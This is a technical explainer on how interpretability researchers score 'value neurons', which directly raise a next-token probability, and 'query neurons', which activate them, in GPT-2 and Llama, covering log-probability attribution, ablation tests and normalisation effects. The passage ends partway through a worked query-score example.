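# Value neurons and query neurons in transformer language models

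## What a neuron is in a transformer, and two ways it can affect a prediction

Value neurons and query neurons are small components that play two different roles in a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2, Llama and nearly all other large language models. A value neuron directly raises the probability of a particular next word. A query neuron sits earlier in the computation and helps activate value neurons. The names come from Yu and Ananiadou's *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Someone looking for where a model stores a fact, perhaps to edit it, may find quite different neurons depending on which role the search picks out.

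### From a prompt to a probability

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model gives a high probability to "Paris". Which neurons make "Paris" likely?

The model begins by turning each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-7B and 1,280 in GPT-2 large. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on:

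$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $A_i^{l}$ is the output of the attention part, and $F_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward part. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, the final vector at the last position of the prompt equals that token's starting vector plus everything the layers added, so we can examine how each added piece affected the prediction of "Paris".

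To make its prediction, the model multiplies that final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the vector with the row for "Paris" is the logit of "Paris", its raw score (Yu and Ananiadou call it the bs-value). The softmax function then converts logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

The pieces of the residual stream make additive contributions to the logits, but not to the probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 2 for "London", 0 for "Lyon" and 0 for "the". "Paris" then has a probability of 44%. A neuron that adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and 3 to that of "London" raises the probability of "Paris" to 73%. A neuron that adds 4 to "Paris" and 3 to "the" raises it to 93%. The first neuron is less useful because it also raises the logit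 of the closest rival, "London". How much a neuron contributes therefore depends on all the logits it adds and on what the residual stream already contains.

GPT-2 and Llama rescale the residual vector to a standard size (normalisation) before each attention and feed-forward part, and again before the unembedding. The final logits split exactly into one share per neuron only if we treat that last rescaling as fixed.

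### Feed-forward neurons as key-value memories

A feed-forward part consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a weighted sum with one term for each of them:

$$F = \sum_{k} m_k\, v_k, \qquad m_k = f(x \cdot s_k)$$

The vector $x$ is the (normalised) residual stream at that position. Neuron $k$ has two sets of weights, a subkey $s_k$ and a subvalue $v_k$. The subkey determines when the neuron fires. The inner product of $x$ with $s_k$, passed through a nonlinear function $f$, gives the coefficient $m_k$. The neuron then adds $v_k$, scaled by $m_k$, to the residual stream. Training fixes the subvalue, so only the coefficient changes from prompt to prompt.

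*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets this formula as a kind of neural memory, and the later work relies on that interpretation. A neural memory is an older kind of network that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a blend of the values that belong to the matching keys. A feed-forward layer does the same, except that its match strengths don't have to sum to one, as they do in a neural memory, so any number of neurons can fire at any strength.

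They checked both halves of the analogy on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the keys, they drew 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 training fragments with the highest coefficients for each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Neurons in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while those in layers 10 to 16 more often responded to a topic, such as television shows. The test was fairly lenient, since a pattern had to cover only three of the 25 fragments and only one student examined each neuron. Still, 65% to 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern.

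For the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each subvalue by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token, a step known as vocabulary projection. They then checked whether the top-scoring token was also the next token in the fragment with the highest coefficient. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The clearest example is a neuron in layer 15 whose subvalue gives "each" the highest score. "Each" is also the next token in 68% of the 50 fragments that activate this neuron most, including one about bees and wasps that "resemble each" other.

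The evidence that keys act as pattern detectors covers every layer, but the evidence that values represent token predictions covers only a minority of neurons in the upper layers. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may use a different vector space, in which case the unembedding matrix is the wrong tool for interpreting them. This matters particularly for query neurons, because a neuron whose projection looks like a random list of words may still be useful to a later layer.

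The same experiments showed that a value neuron is one of many contributors to a prediction and rarely determines it alone. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

Two details complicate the simple formula. The first is bias terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes: a number for each neuron that shifts the point at which it starts to fire, and a constant vector that the layer adds on every input and that belongs to no neuron. The second matters more for Llama. As Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, set out, Llama and Mistral use gated feed-forward layers, in which every neuron has two sets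 of input weights:

$$m_k = (x \cdot u_k)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g_k)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and approaches the input itself for large positive ones. A neuron gated this way fires strongly only when the gate $g_k$ is open and the product with $u_k$ is large. That product can be negative, so the coefficient can be too. A negative coefficient reverses the subvalue's effect, lowering the scores of the tokens it would have promoted and raising the scores of those at the bottom of its projection. Yu and Ananiadou write the coefficient with a single subkey for all models, which is correct for GPT-2 but a simplification for Llama.

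### Attention neurons

Attention layers split up in the same way, although people less often speak of neurons there. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For the position at which the model is predicting, each head computes attention weights over that position and all earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies the vector at each source position by its value matrix $W_V$, scales the result by the attention weight, adds up the results and multiplies the total by its output matrix $W_O$. For one head:

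$$A_i = \sum_{p \le i} \alpha_{i,p}\, W_O W_V\, x_p$$

where $\alpha_{i,p}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $p$. In between the two matrices the head has a small number of inner dimensions, 128 in Llama-7B. Written out one dimension at a time, the same expression becomes:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \sum_{p \le i} \underbrace{\alpha_{i,p}\,(r_k \cdot x_p)}_{\text{coefficient}}\; o_k$$

Each inner dimension $k$ is an attention neuron. Row $r_k$ of the value matrix is its subkey and column $o_k$ of the output matrix is its subvalue. The coefficient is the attention weight times the inner product of the subkey with the source position's vector. In the running example, the model makes its prediction at "is", but the useful information is at "France". An attention neuron can add a vector that favours "Paris" at "is" if the head puts a good share of its attention on "France" and the vector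 at "France" has a large inner product with the neuron's subkey.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama independently defined the same unit in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Their neuron activation is the coefficient above summed over all source positions. They point out that no activation function favours positive values in attention neurons, so neither sign naturally means "off". In the models they examined, most attention neurons had coefficients distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, while a minority had distributions centred elsewhere or with two peaks.

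Llama-7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 attention neurons and 11,008 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 483,328. GPT-2 large has 36 layers, each with 1,280 attention neurons and 5,120 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 230,400. Feed-forward neurons outnumber attention neurons by nearly three to one in Llama-7B and by four to one in GPT-2 large.

### Two roles for the same units

For a given prompt and target token, a value neuron is a neuron whose output directly raises the probability of that token, through the residual stream and the unembedding, without relying on any later layer. A query neuron is a neuron in an earlier layer whose output helps activate a value neuron. Its output is added to the residual stream, which feeds into the value neuron's layer and increases that neuron's coefficient. A neuron can be a query neuron whether or not its own subvalue promotes the target token.

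"Value neuron" and "query neuron" are roles that a neuron plays on a particular prompt. Every neuron has a subkey and a subvalue, and its weights alone don't determine its role. A neuron that adds a "French cities" direction might raise the logit of "Paris" on our prompt but have little effect on "The capital of Japan is", where its coefficient stays near zero. A neuron can also play both roles on the same prompt. Suppose a feed-forward neuron in layer 20 of Llama-7B adds a vector that raises the logit of "Paris", and that vector also has a large inner product with the subkey of a layer 25 neuron that promotes "Paris". The layer 20 neuron is then both a value neuron and a query neuron. A neuron may also lower the target's logit, either directly or by damping a neuron that would have raised it.

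A query neuron must be computed before the value neuron it activates. The two can still be in the same layer, because an attention neuron in layer 20 adds its output before the feed-forward neurons of layer 20 are computed. They can also be at different positions. When an attention neuron carries "Paris" from the position of "France" to the position of "is", the query neurons that activate it may be at "France".

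Upstream neurons can affect a feed-forward value neuron through one quantity, its coefficient, which depends only on the vector at its own position. An attention neuron's coefficient has two factors, so an upstream neuron can raise it either by making the source vector fit the subkey better or by increasing the head's attention to that source. This makes the activation of attention neurons harder to trace, and a score that measures only the fit with the subkey will miss changes in where the head attends.

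### Direct and indirect effects

The two roles correspond, roughly, to a standard distinction in causal analysis. A neuron's total effect is what changes in the output when the neuron stops firing and the rest of the model responds to its absence. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses it as a difference between two probabilities of the output $y$ given the input $x$:

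$$P(y \mid x, n = \bar{u}) - P(y \mid x, n = 0)$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the neuron's actual activation. The direct effect is the part that remains if one holds the outputs of all later layers fixed and removes only the neuron's own vector from the final sum. Everything else, the part that travels through later layers, is the indirect effect. Because softmax and the layers themselves are nonlinear, the two parts need not add up neatly to the total.

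A value neuron has a positive direct effect on the target token, and a query neuron has an indirect effect through value neurons. Neurons can also have indirect effects in other ways, for instance by strengthening a later neuron that suppresses "London". Query neurons therefore account for part of the indirect effects in a model, and how large a part has to be measured.

The usual way to measure a neuron's total effect is ablation, which means setting its output or parameters to zero, or its output to its average value, and running the model again. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply, the neuron mattered. Ablation alone does not show why, since removing either a value neuron or a query neuron can lower that probability. Ablating the neurons in Llama-7B one at a time would also take 483,328 extra runs per prompt. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*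 replaces those runs with an approximation that multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output probability. Yu and Ananiadou instead score neurons from the vectors of a single ordinary run and use ablation to check the result.

The effect of ablating a neuron also depends on what replaces its output. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and to about 50% with each neuron's mean. With activations taken from unrelated inputs, it fell to between 18% and 27%. Zero is a reasonable replacement for most attention neurons because most of them stay close to zero anyway. Activations from unrelated inputs do extra damage because they add noise to the input of later layers.

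Ablation studies often report the damage as a change in mean reciprocal rank (MRR) alongside the change in probability. The reciprocal rank for a prompt is 1 divided by the rank of the correct token, and MRR is the average over all prompts. If "Paris" falls from first place to fourth, its reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.25. MRR is much less sensitive to changes further down the ranking, where a fall from rank 100 to rank 1,000 lowers the reciprocal rank by less than 0.01.

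### Where the names come from, and what else they mean

Yu and colleagues introduced the idea in a December 2023 preprint, mainly about the feed-forward layers of a 16-layer model. They described how a subvalue could work as a "value", changing the output distribution directly, or as a "query", activating other subvalues in higher layers, but they did not yet name two kinds of neuron. The version that Yu and Ananiadou published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024 extended the analysis to attention neurons and to GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, and gave the neurons their present names. Yu and Ananiadou criticized earlier methods that also needed little computation because most of them found only value neurons.

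The terms come from the memory analogy. A memory matches a query against a key and returns a value. In a transformer, the outputs of upstream neurons make up the query, a later neuron's subkey is the key, and its subvalue is the value returned. These terms are separate from the query, key and value matrices in attention. A head's query and key matrices produce its attention weights, and its value matrix transforms the vectors that the head moves between positions. Each attention neuron contains a row of the value matrix, but it can act as either a value neuron or a query neuron.

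The "query-relevant neurons" of Chen and colleagues are a different concept, in which "query" means the question a user asks the model. A neuron is query-relevant if it is closely tied to the fact that answers the question. Such a neuron could be a value neuron, a query neuron or both.

"Value neurons" is the more confusing term, because since 2025 several groups have used it for neurons connected with values in the everyday sense. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons that fire more often on prompts describing a human value than on prompts describing its opposite. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, study feed-forward neurons of the kind described above. They look at those whose output weights point along directions for benevolence, power and the other basic human values listed by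 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "neuron" for a different unit, a single coordinate of the residual stream. A value neuron there is one that helps to predict the expected reward, meaning the chance that the model will end up with a correct answer. The paper takes the term from neuroscience, and its value neurons have no particular connection with any one next token.

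## Scoring the neurons that write the prediction

Yu and Ananiadou use a score called the log probability increase to find value neurons. The score is how much the log probability of the target token rises when a neuron's output is added to the residual stream.

### From one run to a ranked list

The procedure starts with a prompt and a target token, such as "The capital of France is" and "Paris". The target is usually the correct answer, but it can be any token. The same run would give a different ranking of neurons if the target were "London".

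Next, one runs the model on the prompt and stores the residual vector at the last position before each attention and feed-forward layer, along with the coefficient of every neuron that writes there. Neurons that write to other positions don't get this kind of score, but information at "France" still affects the scores through the coefficients of attention neurons.

Multiplying a neuron's coefficient by its subvalue gives the vector $v$ that the neuron adds. For an attention neuron in layer $l$ and a target token $w$, the score is

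$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + v) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1})$$

The baseline for a feed-forward neuron also includes $A^l$, the output of the same layer's attention part:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^{l} + v) - \log p(w \mid h^{l-1} + A^{l})$$

In both formulas, $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability that $w$ would get if the model multiplied the vector $x$ by the unembedding matrix and applied softmax. The last step is to rank the neurons by score. A score of 0 means that the neuron left the target's probability unchanged, 0.69 means that the neuron doubled it, and a negative score means that the neuron lowered it.

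An attention neuron adds a separate vector for each source position, and one can score these vectors separately or sum them first. Yu and Ananiadou count them separately when they break the final vector into its parts. For a six-token prompt in Llama-7B, this gives about 1.14 million vectors, compared with 483,328 if each attention neuron counts once.

The baseline in these formulas is the residual stream at the neuron's layer. The score therefore measures how much the neuron changes the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. It ignores the other neurons in the same part and everything in later layers. The neuron's direct effect, which is measured on the final sum, usually has the same sign as the score but can differ in size.

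### A four-token example

Yu and Ananiadou illustrate the score with a vocabulary of four tokens. Suppose the residual stream gives the tokens logits of [1, 2, 3, 4], which correspond to probabilities of 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. The target is the first token. The table shows the effect of a neuron adding different logits to these. The paper gives the probabilities to two decimal places, and the scores are calculated from the logits.

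| Logits the neuron adds | New logits | New probability of the first token | Log probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 1, 1] | [4, 3, 4, 5] | 20% | 1.81 |
| [6, 4, 4, 4] | [7, 6, 7, 8] | 20% | 1.81 |
| [6, 2, 2, 2] | [7, 4, 5, 6] | 64% | 3.00 |
| −[6, 2, 2, 2] | [−5, 0, 1, 2] | 0.06% | −3.97 |
| [1, 1, 1, 3] | [2, 3, 4, 7] | 0.6% | −1.63 |

The neurons in the top two rows get the same score, although one adds 3 to the target's logit and the other adds 6. Each puts the target 2 ahead of every other token, and only such differences matter. A little algebra shows why. The score equals

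$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = v_w - \log \sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\, e^{v_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the logit that the neuron adds to token $k$. The second term is a kind of average of all the added logits, weighted by how likely each token already was. Adding the same number to every logit raises both terms equally and leaves the score unchanged. For a neuron with a small output, the score is close to the target's added logit minus the ordinary weighted average. That weighting is why, in the earlier example, the neuron that also raised "London" did less for "Paris".

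The vector [6, 2, 2, 2] is [3, 1, 1, 1] with twice the coefficient. The doubled vector raises the log probability by 3.00, less than the 3.63 it would add if scores added up. The first copy lifts the target from 3% to 20%, and the second, which starts from 20%, adds only 1.19.

Suppose the two copies come from different neurons. If both neurons are in the same feed-forward part, each scores 1.81, because the procedure scores them against the same baseline. If one is in an earlier layer, it scores 1.81 and the later one scores 1.19, even though they add identical vectors and removing either one from the final sum would lower the log probability by 1.19. The score depends partly on a neuron's layer, so small score differences between neurons in different layers don't mean much.

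The table's fourth row shows the same neuron with a negative coefficient, which can occur in Llama. A score that uses only the coefficient's size would treat the two cases alike.

### Why the score uses log probability

The plain increase in probability looks like a more natural score, and it uses the same two vectors. Its drawback is that it favours neurons that write late. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers*, explain this with a neuron that adds $l$ to the target's logit and nothing to any other token. The new probability is

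$$F(l) = \frac{A e^{l}}{A e^{l} + B}$$

where $A$ is the exponential of the target's existing logit and $B$ is the sum of the exponentials for all other tokens. In the lower layers $A$ is usually tiny compared with $B$. The curve of $F$ is almost flat there and becomes steep later, while the curve of $\log F$ is closer to a straight line.

As the target's logit increases, its probability $p$ rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and its log probability rises at a rate of $1-p$. When $p$ is small, the first rate is close to 0 and the second is close to 1. For example, adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.27%, and a probability of 20% to 40%. The second addition is about 120 times as important as the first when measured by probability increase, but about 30% less important when measured by log probability increase.

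Yu and Ananiadou checked whether real vectors behave this way. For each sentence, they took 61 evenly spaced points, numbered 0 to 60, on the straight line from the last position's starting vector to its final vector. At each point they computed the probability and the log probability of the correct token. Averaged over sentences, the log probability in Llama-7B rose roughly linearly from point 0 to point 40 and more slowly after that. The probability rose roughly linearly only from point 40 to point 60. The curves for GPT-2 large were similar.

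This experiment shows how each measure responds to equal steps along a straight line between two vectors. The residual stream does not follow that line, because real layers add vectors of different lengths in different directions. Point 40, for example, is two-thirds of the way along the line and does not correspond to any particular layer.

The choice of measure changes which neurons rank highest. In Llama-7B, whose last layer is layer 31, Yu and Ananiadou selected the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each sentence. The neurons selected by probability increase were in layers 23 to 31, while those selected by log probability increase were in layers 17 to 31. Someone who used only the probability increase would conclude that value neurons are confined to the last quarter or so of the model, but that conclusion would be partly due to the shape of the softmax function.

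Log probability has the opposite but milder bias. Its slope falls as the target becomes more likely, so a neuron scores lower for raising the probability from 50% to 80% than for raising it from 5% to 10%. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that their score undervalues the deepest layers to some extent. It still finds many neurons there, which they attribute to how much information those neurons carry. They suggest that a better method might reflect the importance of the deepest layers more accurately.

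### Eight scores compared

Yu and Ananiadou compared the log probability increase with seven other scores that also need only one run. They took general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and kept those whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They also required the model to rank the correct token among its top ten predictions and above other words of the same type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

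The table lists the eight scores, where $m$ is the coefficient, $v$ is the subvalue before scaling, and $x$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward part adds its output. The rank is the target's place in the subvalue's projection into the vocabulary.

| Score | Formula | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the target | Compares with the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability increase | $\log p(w \mid x+mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$ | yes | yes | yes |
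| Probability increase | $p(w \mid x+mv) - p(w \mid x)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Log probability | $\log p(w \mid mv)$ | yes | yes | no |
| Coefficient and rank | $\lvert m\rvert / \mathrm{rank}(w)$ | yes | yes | no |
| Rank | $1/\mathrm{rank}(w)$ | no | yes | no |
| Coefficient and norm | $\lvert m\rvert \, \lvert v\rvert$ | yes | no | no |
| Coefficient | $\lvert m\rvert$ | yes | no | no |
| Norm | $\lvert v\rvert$ | no | no | no |

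For each sentence, the researchers took the ten feed-forward neurons that scored highest under each score, set their parameters to zero and ran the model again. They then measured how far the correct token's MRR, probability and log probability fell. A larger fall means the score found more important neurons.

The log probability increase did best on all three measures. Ablating the ten neurons it selected cut the average probability of the correct token by more than half in both models, from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons in total, and Llama-7B has 352,256.

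The norm fails because it measures only the length of a fixed vector. It selects the same ten neurons for every prompt, whether the answer is "Paris" or "seven", and whether or not those neurons fire. The coefficient changes with the prompt, but it measures only how strongly a neuron fires, and a neuron that fires strongly might raise the logit of a comma. Multiplying the coefficient by the norm gives the length of the vector the neuron writes, but not how that vector affects the target.

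The rank has the opposite weakness because it can identify neurons that are inactive on the prompt, as long as their subvalues favour the target. Combining the rank with the coefficient fixes this, but the combined score ignores the coefficient's sign, so a neuron that strongly suppresses the target can get a high score.

Among the scores that ignore the residual stream, the log probability $\log p(w \mid mv)$ is the most plausible. Yu and Ananiadou compare it to direct logit attribution, a common technique that uses vocabulary projection to measure a component's contribution to each logit. Such a score misses how a vector's effect depends on the logits already present, as Yu (2023) shows with an example in a blog post about the original preprint. Three tokens have logits of [1, 2, 3], and the target is the third, with a probability of 67%. A vector that adds [1, 4, 5] and one that adds [4,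 1, 5] each give the target a probability of 72% when projected alone. But adding them to the residual stream raises the target's probability to 88% and 95% respectively, because the first vector raises the closest rival's logit more.

The ablation test supports the log probability increase, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the score. Setting a neuron's parameters to zero switches it off at every position, while the score covers only what the neuron writes at the last position. Ablation also counts indirect effects. A neuron in layer 17 of Llama-7B has 14 more layers after it, so some of the damage from ablating it may come from its role as a query neuron. This favors a score that selects neurons in somewhat earlier layers over one that selects only very late neurons, which could partly explain why the log probability increase did better than the probability increase.

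An earlier comparison gives less independent support. Yu and colleagues compared their score with three others (the coefficient, the coefficient times the norm, and the rank) on 1,000 random sentences in the 16-layer model. Their score did best there too, but this was likely because they judged the chosen neurons by how much they raised the probability of the predicted token, which is almost the same quantity the score is built on.

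### How the scores add up

The same formula works for the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer, and at this level the scores add up exactly. Each score is the log probability after the layer adds its output minus the log probability before, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum over the whole model. The total is the final log probability minus the log probability given by the last token's starting vector.

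For neurons, the sum is only approximate, because every neuron in a part has the same baseline. Yu and colleagues tested the approximation in one feed-forward layer of their 16-layer model. They added together the outputs of the neurons with positive scores, one at a time, from the lowest score to the highest. At each step they compared the sum of the separate scores with the score of the combined vector. The two rose together in roughly a straight line, and Yu and colleagues concluded that one can divide a layer's contribution among its neurons in proportion to their scores.

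That conclusion goes a little further than the test, which left out all the neurons with negative scores. The totals that Yu and Ananiadou report for the feed-forward layers of Llama-7B allow a check that includes them:

| | Language | Capital | Country | Colour | Number | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward parts | 1.74 | 4.30 | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.60 | 3.05 |
| All neurons | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
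| Neurons with positive scores | 77.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Top 100 neurons | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

If the neuron scores were exactly additive, the top two rows would match. For five of the six types of answer, the neuron total is between 16% and 44% too high, and for months it is 8% too low. We would expect the excess if neurons in the same layer tend to raise the same tokens, as the two identical neurons did in the four-token example. The approximation is good enough for ranking neurons or comparing large groups, but not for saying that a neuron supplied a certain percentage of a prediction.

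### How concentrated the scores are

The same table shows how much the positive and negative scores cancel. For language answers, the feed-forward neurons' positive scores add up to 77.4 and all their scores to only 2.5, so the negative scores must add up to about −75. The feed-forward layers therefore add little net support for the correct answer. The scores cancel even more completely in GPT-2 large, where the positive scores for language answers add up to 70.1 and all the scores to 0.0.

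Yu and Ananiadou observe that the scores of the top 100 feed-forward neurons have a total similar to that of all feed-forward neurons. This is roughly true for numbers, where the totals are 6.6 and 6.5, but not for languages, where they are 6.4 and 2.5. The comparison also makes the scores look more concentrated than they are, because negative scores offset positive ones in the total for all neurons. For language answers, the top 100 neurons contribute about 8% of the total of the positive scores. Their average score is 0.064, so a typical one multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.07.

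Positive and negative scores cancel less among attention neurons. For language answers in Llama-7B, the positive scores add up to 30.5, and all the scores together add up to 6.7. The top 200 neurons' scores add up to 5.0, about a sixth of the positive total. In GPT-2 large, these three sums are 28.8, 7.3 and 5.7.

The earlier work also found that many neurons shared the contribution. Yu reports that in the 16-layer model, the ten highest-scoring neurons in a feed-forward layer never supplied more than 35% of that layer's contribution. The top neurons' share was larger in the upper layers, though he notes that this may be mainly because fewer neurons there contributed at all.

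Removing a small group of neurons can still change the prediction when support and opposition nearly balance, much as a few votes can decide a close election. This fits the finding that ablating the top 300 value neurons nearly eliminates the correct answer. The remaining neurons also matter, because they contribute the rest of the support and opposition.

### The final normalisation

The formula for $p(w \mid x)$ above follows the published equations, which leave out the final normalisation. In GPT-2 and Llama, that step divides the vector by a measure of its size (in GPT-2, the standard deviation of its entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant. Anyone implementing the score has to decide how to handle this step, and the choice affects the results.

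Leaving out the normalisation puts the logits on the wrong scale. Suppose it would have halved every logit in the four-token example. The residual stream then gives [0.5, 1, 1.5, 2], the neuron adds [1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5], and the neuron's score drops from 1.81 to 0.84. Changing the scale can also change how the neurons rank, because it changes how likely the other tokens were before the neuron's contribution is added.

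A common alternative is to calculate the scale once, from the residual vector of the ordinary run, and treat it as fixed. This keeps the logits additive and makes it possible to compute each subvalue's logits in advance. But this approach ignores that a neuron's own output changes the size of the residual vector, and therefore every logit.

One can also recalculate the scale separately for $x$ and $x + v$. The score then includes the neuron's effect on the scale, but contributions to the logits no longer add exactly. Neuron scores already add only approximately, and this change makes it harder to predict how closely they will add.

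Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that a fixed scale can cause. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector and recalculated the normalisation. They then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the estimate from direct logit attribution, which uses the fixed scale. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a version of the model without these normalisation layers, and its error was zero.

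The experiment found the 49% error for whole heads. An error that large would be serious for individual neurons, but a head in GPT-2 Small combines 64 attention neurons, and its output can change the size of the residual vector much more than a typical neuron can. The evidence for feed-forward neurons is more reassuring, with one important exception.

### Neurons that act through the normalisation

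The exception is a group called entropy neurons, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Other researchers had already noticed these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 models. They have unusually large output weights, but projecting those weights into the vocabulary gives nearly the same logit for every token. By the rule from the four-token example, they should hardly affect the prediction. But training usually penalises large weights, so a model is unlikely to keep them unless they are useful.

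Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to logits for 50,257 tokens, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found them with a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into directions ordered by strength. The strength drops sharply towards zero at around the 755th direction. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these weak directions. Their output makes the residual vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

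In the four-token example, halving the logits [1, 2, 3, 4] lowers the probability of the most likely token from 64% to 46% and raises that of the least likely from 3% to 10%. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same. Switching off a neuron that has this effect makes the model more confident.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. They measured this once with the normalisation scale allowed to change and once with it held fixed. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the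 effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

They found the same kind of neuron in LLaMA2 7B, the successor to the Llama-7B model that Yu and Ananiadou studied, and in the Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B models. When Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2, its entropy neurons became inactive, which adds a different kind of support.

The log probability increase scores entropy neurons differently depending on the implementation. With a fixed scale, or without the final normalisation, they score close to zero however much they change the probability of the correct answer. Recalculating the scale each time can give them large positive or negative scores. An entropy neuron that flattens the distribution would then look like a value neuron for "Paris" if "Paris" was an unlikely answer, and like a neuron that suppresses "Paris" if it was already the most likely answer,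 even though the neuron's output has nothing to do with Paris.

Entropy neurons barely affect which token ranks first, so missing them matters little when looking for where a model stores a fact. It matters more when explaining the probability itself, such as why a model gives the correct answer 20% instead of 60%. Entropy neurons are also a reason not to rank neurons by norm, since that would favour neurons with large weights but little influence on the choice of token.

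In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found a second kind of confidence neuron, which causes a different problem. These token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text. When such a neuron shifts the prediction towards common tokens, it raises the probability of a common answer such as "red" or "two". It would therefore have a positive log probability increase and count as a value neuron on that prompt, even though it would raise the same tokens' probabilities for any other question.

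A high score for one target doesn't distinguish these cases from neurons that respond to the content of the question. Comparing the scores for two similar tokens is more informative, because a neuron that merely favours common words would contribute little to the difference between two words of similar frequency. Yu made a similar comparison for "The capital of France is", looking at how much each layer raised the logit of "Paris" above that of "London" or "Bordeaux".

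## Scoring the neurons that activate value neurons

To find query neurons, Yu and Ananiadou take the inner product of an upstream neuron's output with the subkey of a value neuron. A large positive result means the output raises the value neuron's coefficient. The target token affects this calculation only through the choice of value neurons, so one has to find those first.

### How a coefficient splits into shares

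Upstream neurons affect a feed-forward value neuron only through the vector $x$ that it receives. With a single subkey $s$, as in GPT-2, the coefficient is $f(s \cdot x)$. The vector $x$ is the residual stream at that point, which is a sum:

$$x = h^0 + \sum_j m_j v_j$$

Here $h^0$ is the position's starting vector, and $m_j v_j$ is the output of upstream neuron $j$ (its coefficient times its subvalue). The inner product of $s$ with a sum equals the sum of the separate inner products:

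$$s \cdot x = s \cdot h^0 + \sum_j m_j\,(s \cdot v_j)$$

Each upstream output therefore has a share of the total, called its query score. A layer's share is the sum of its neurons' shares. These formulas omit normalisation and bias terms, which appear below.

In a simple example of how the shares work, a value neuron has the subkey (1, −1, 2) and uses the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron receives an embedding and the outputs of three upstream neurons, A, B and C.

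| Upstream vector | Share | Coefficient if we remove this vector |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| A (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| B (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 3 |
| C (−1, 1, 0) | −2 | 5 |

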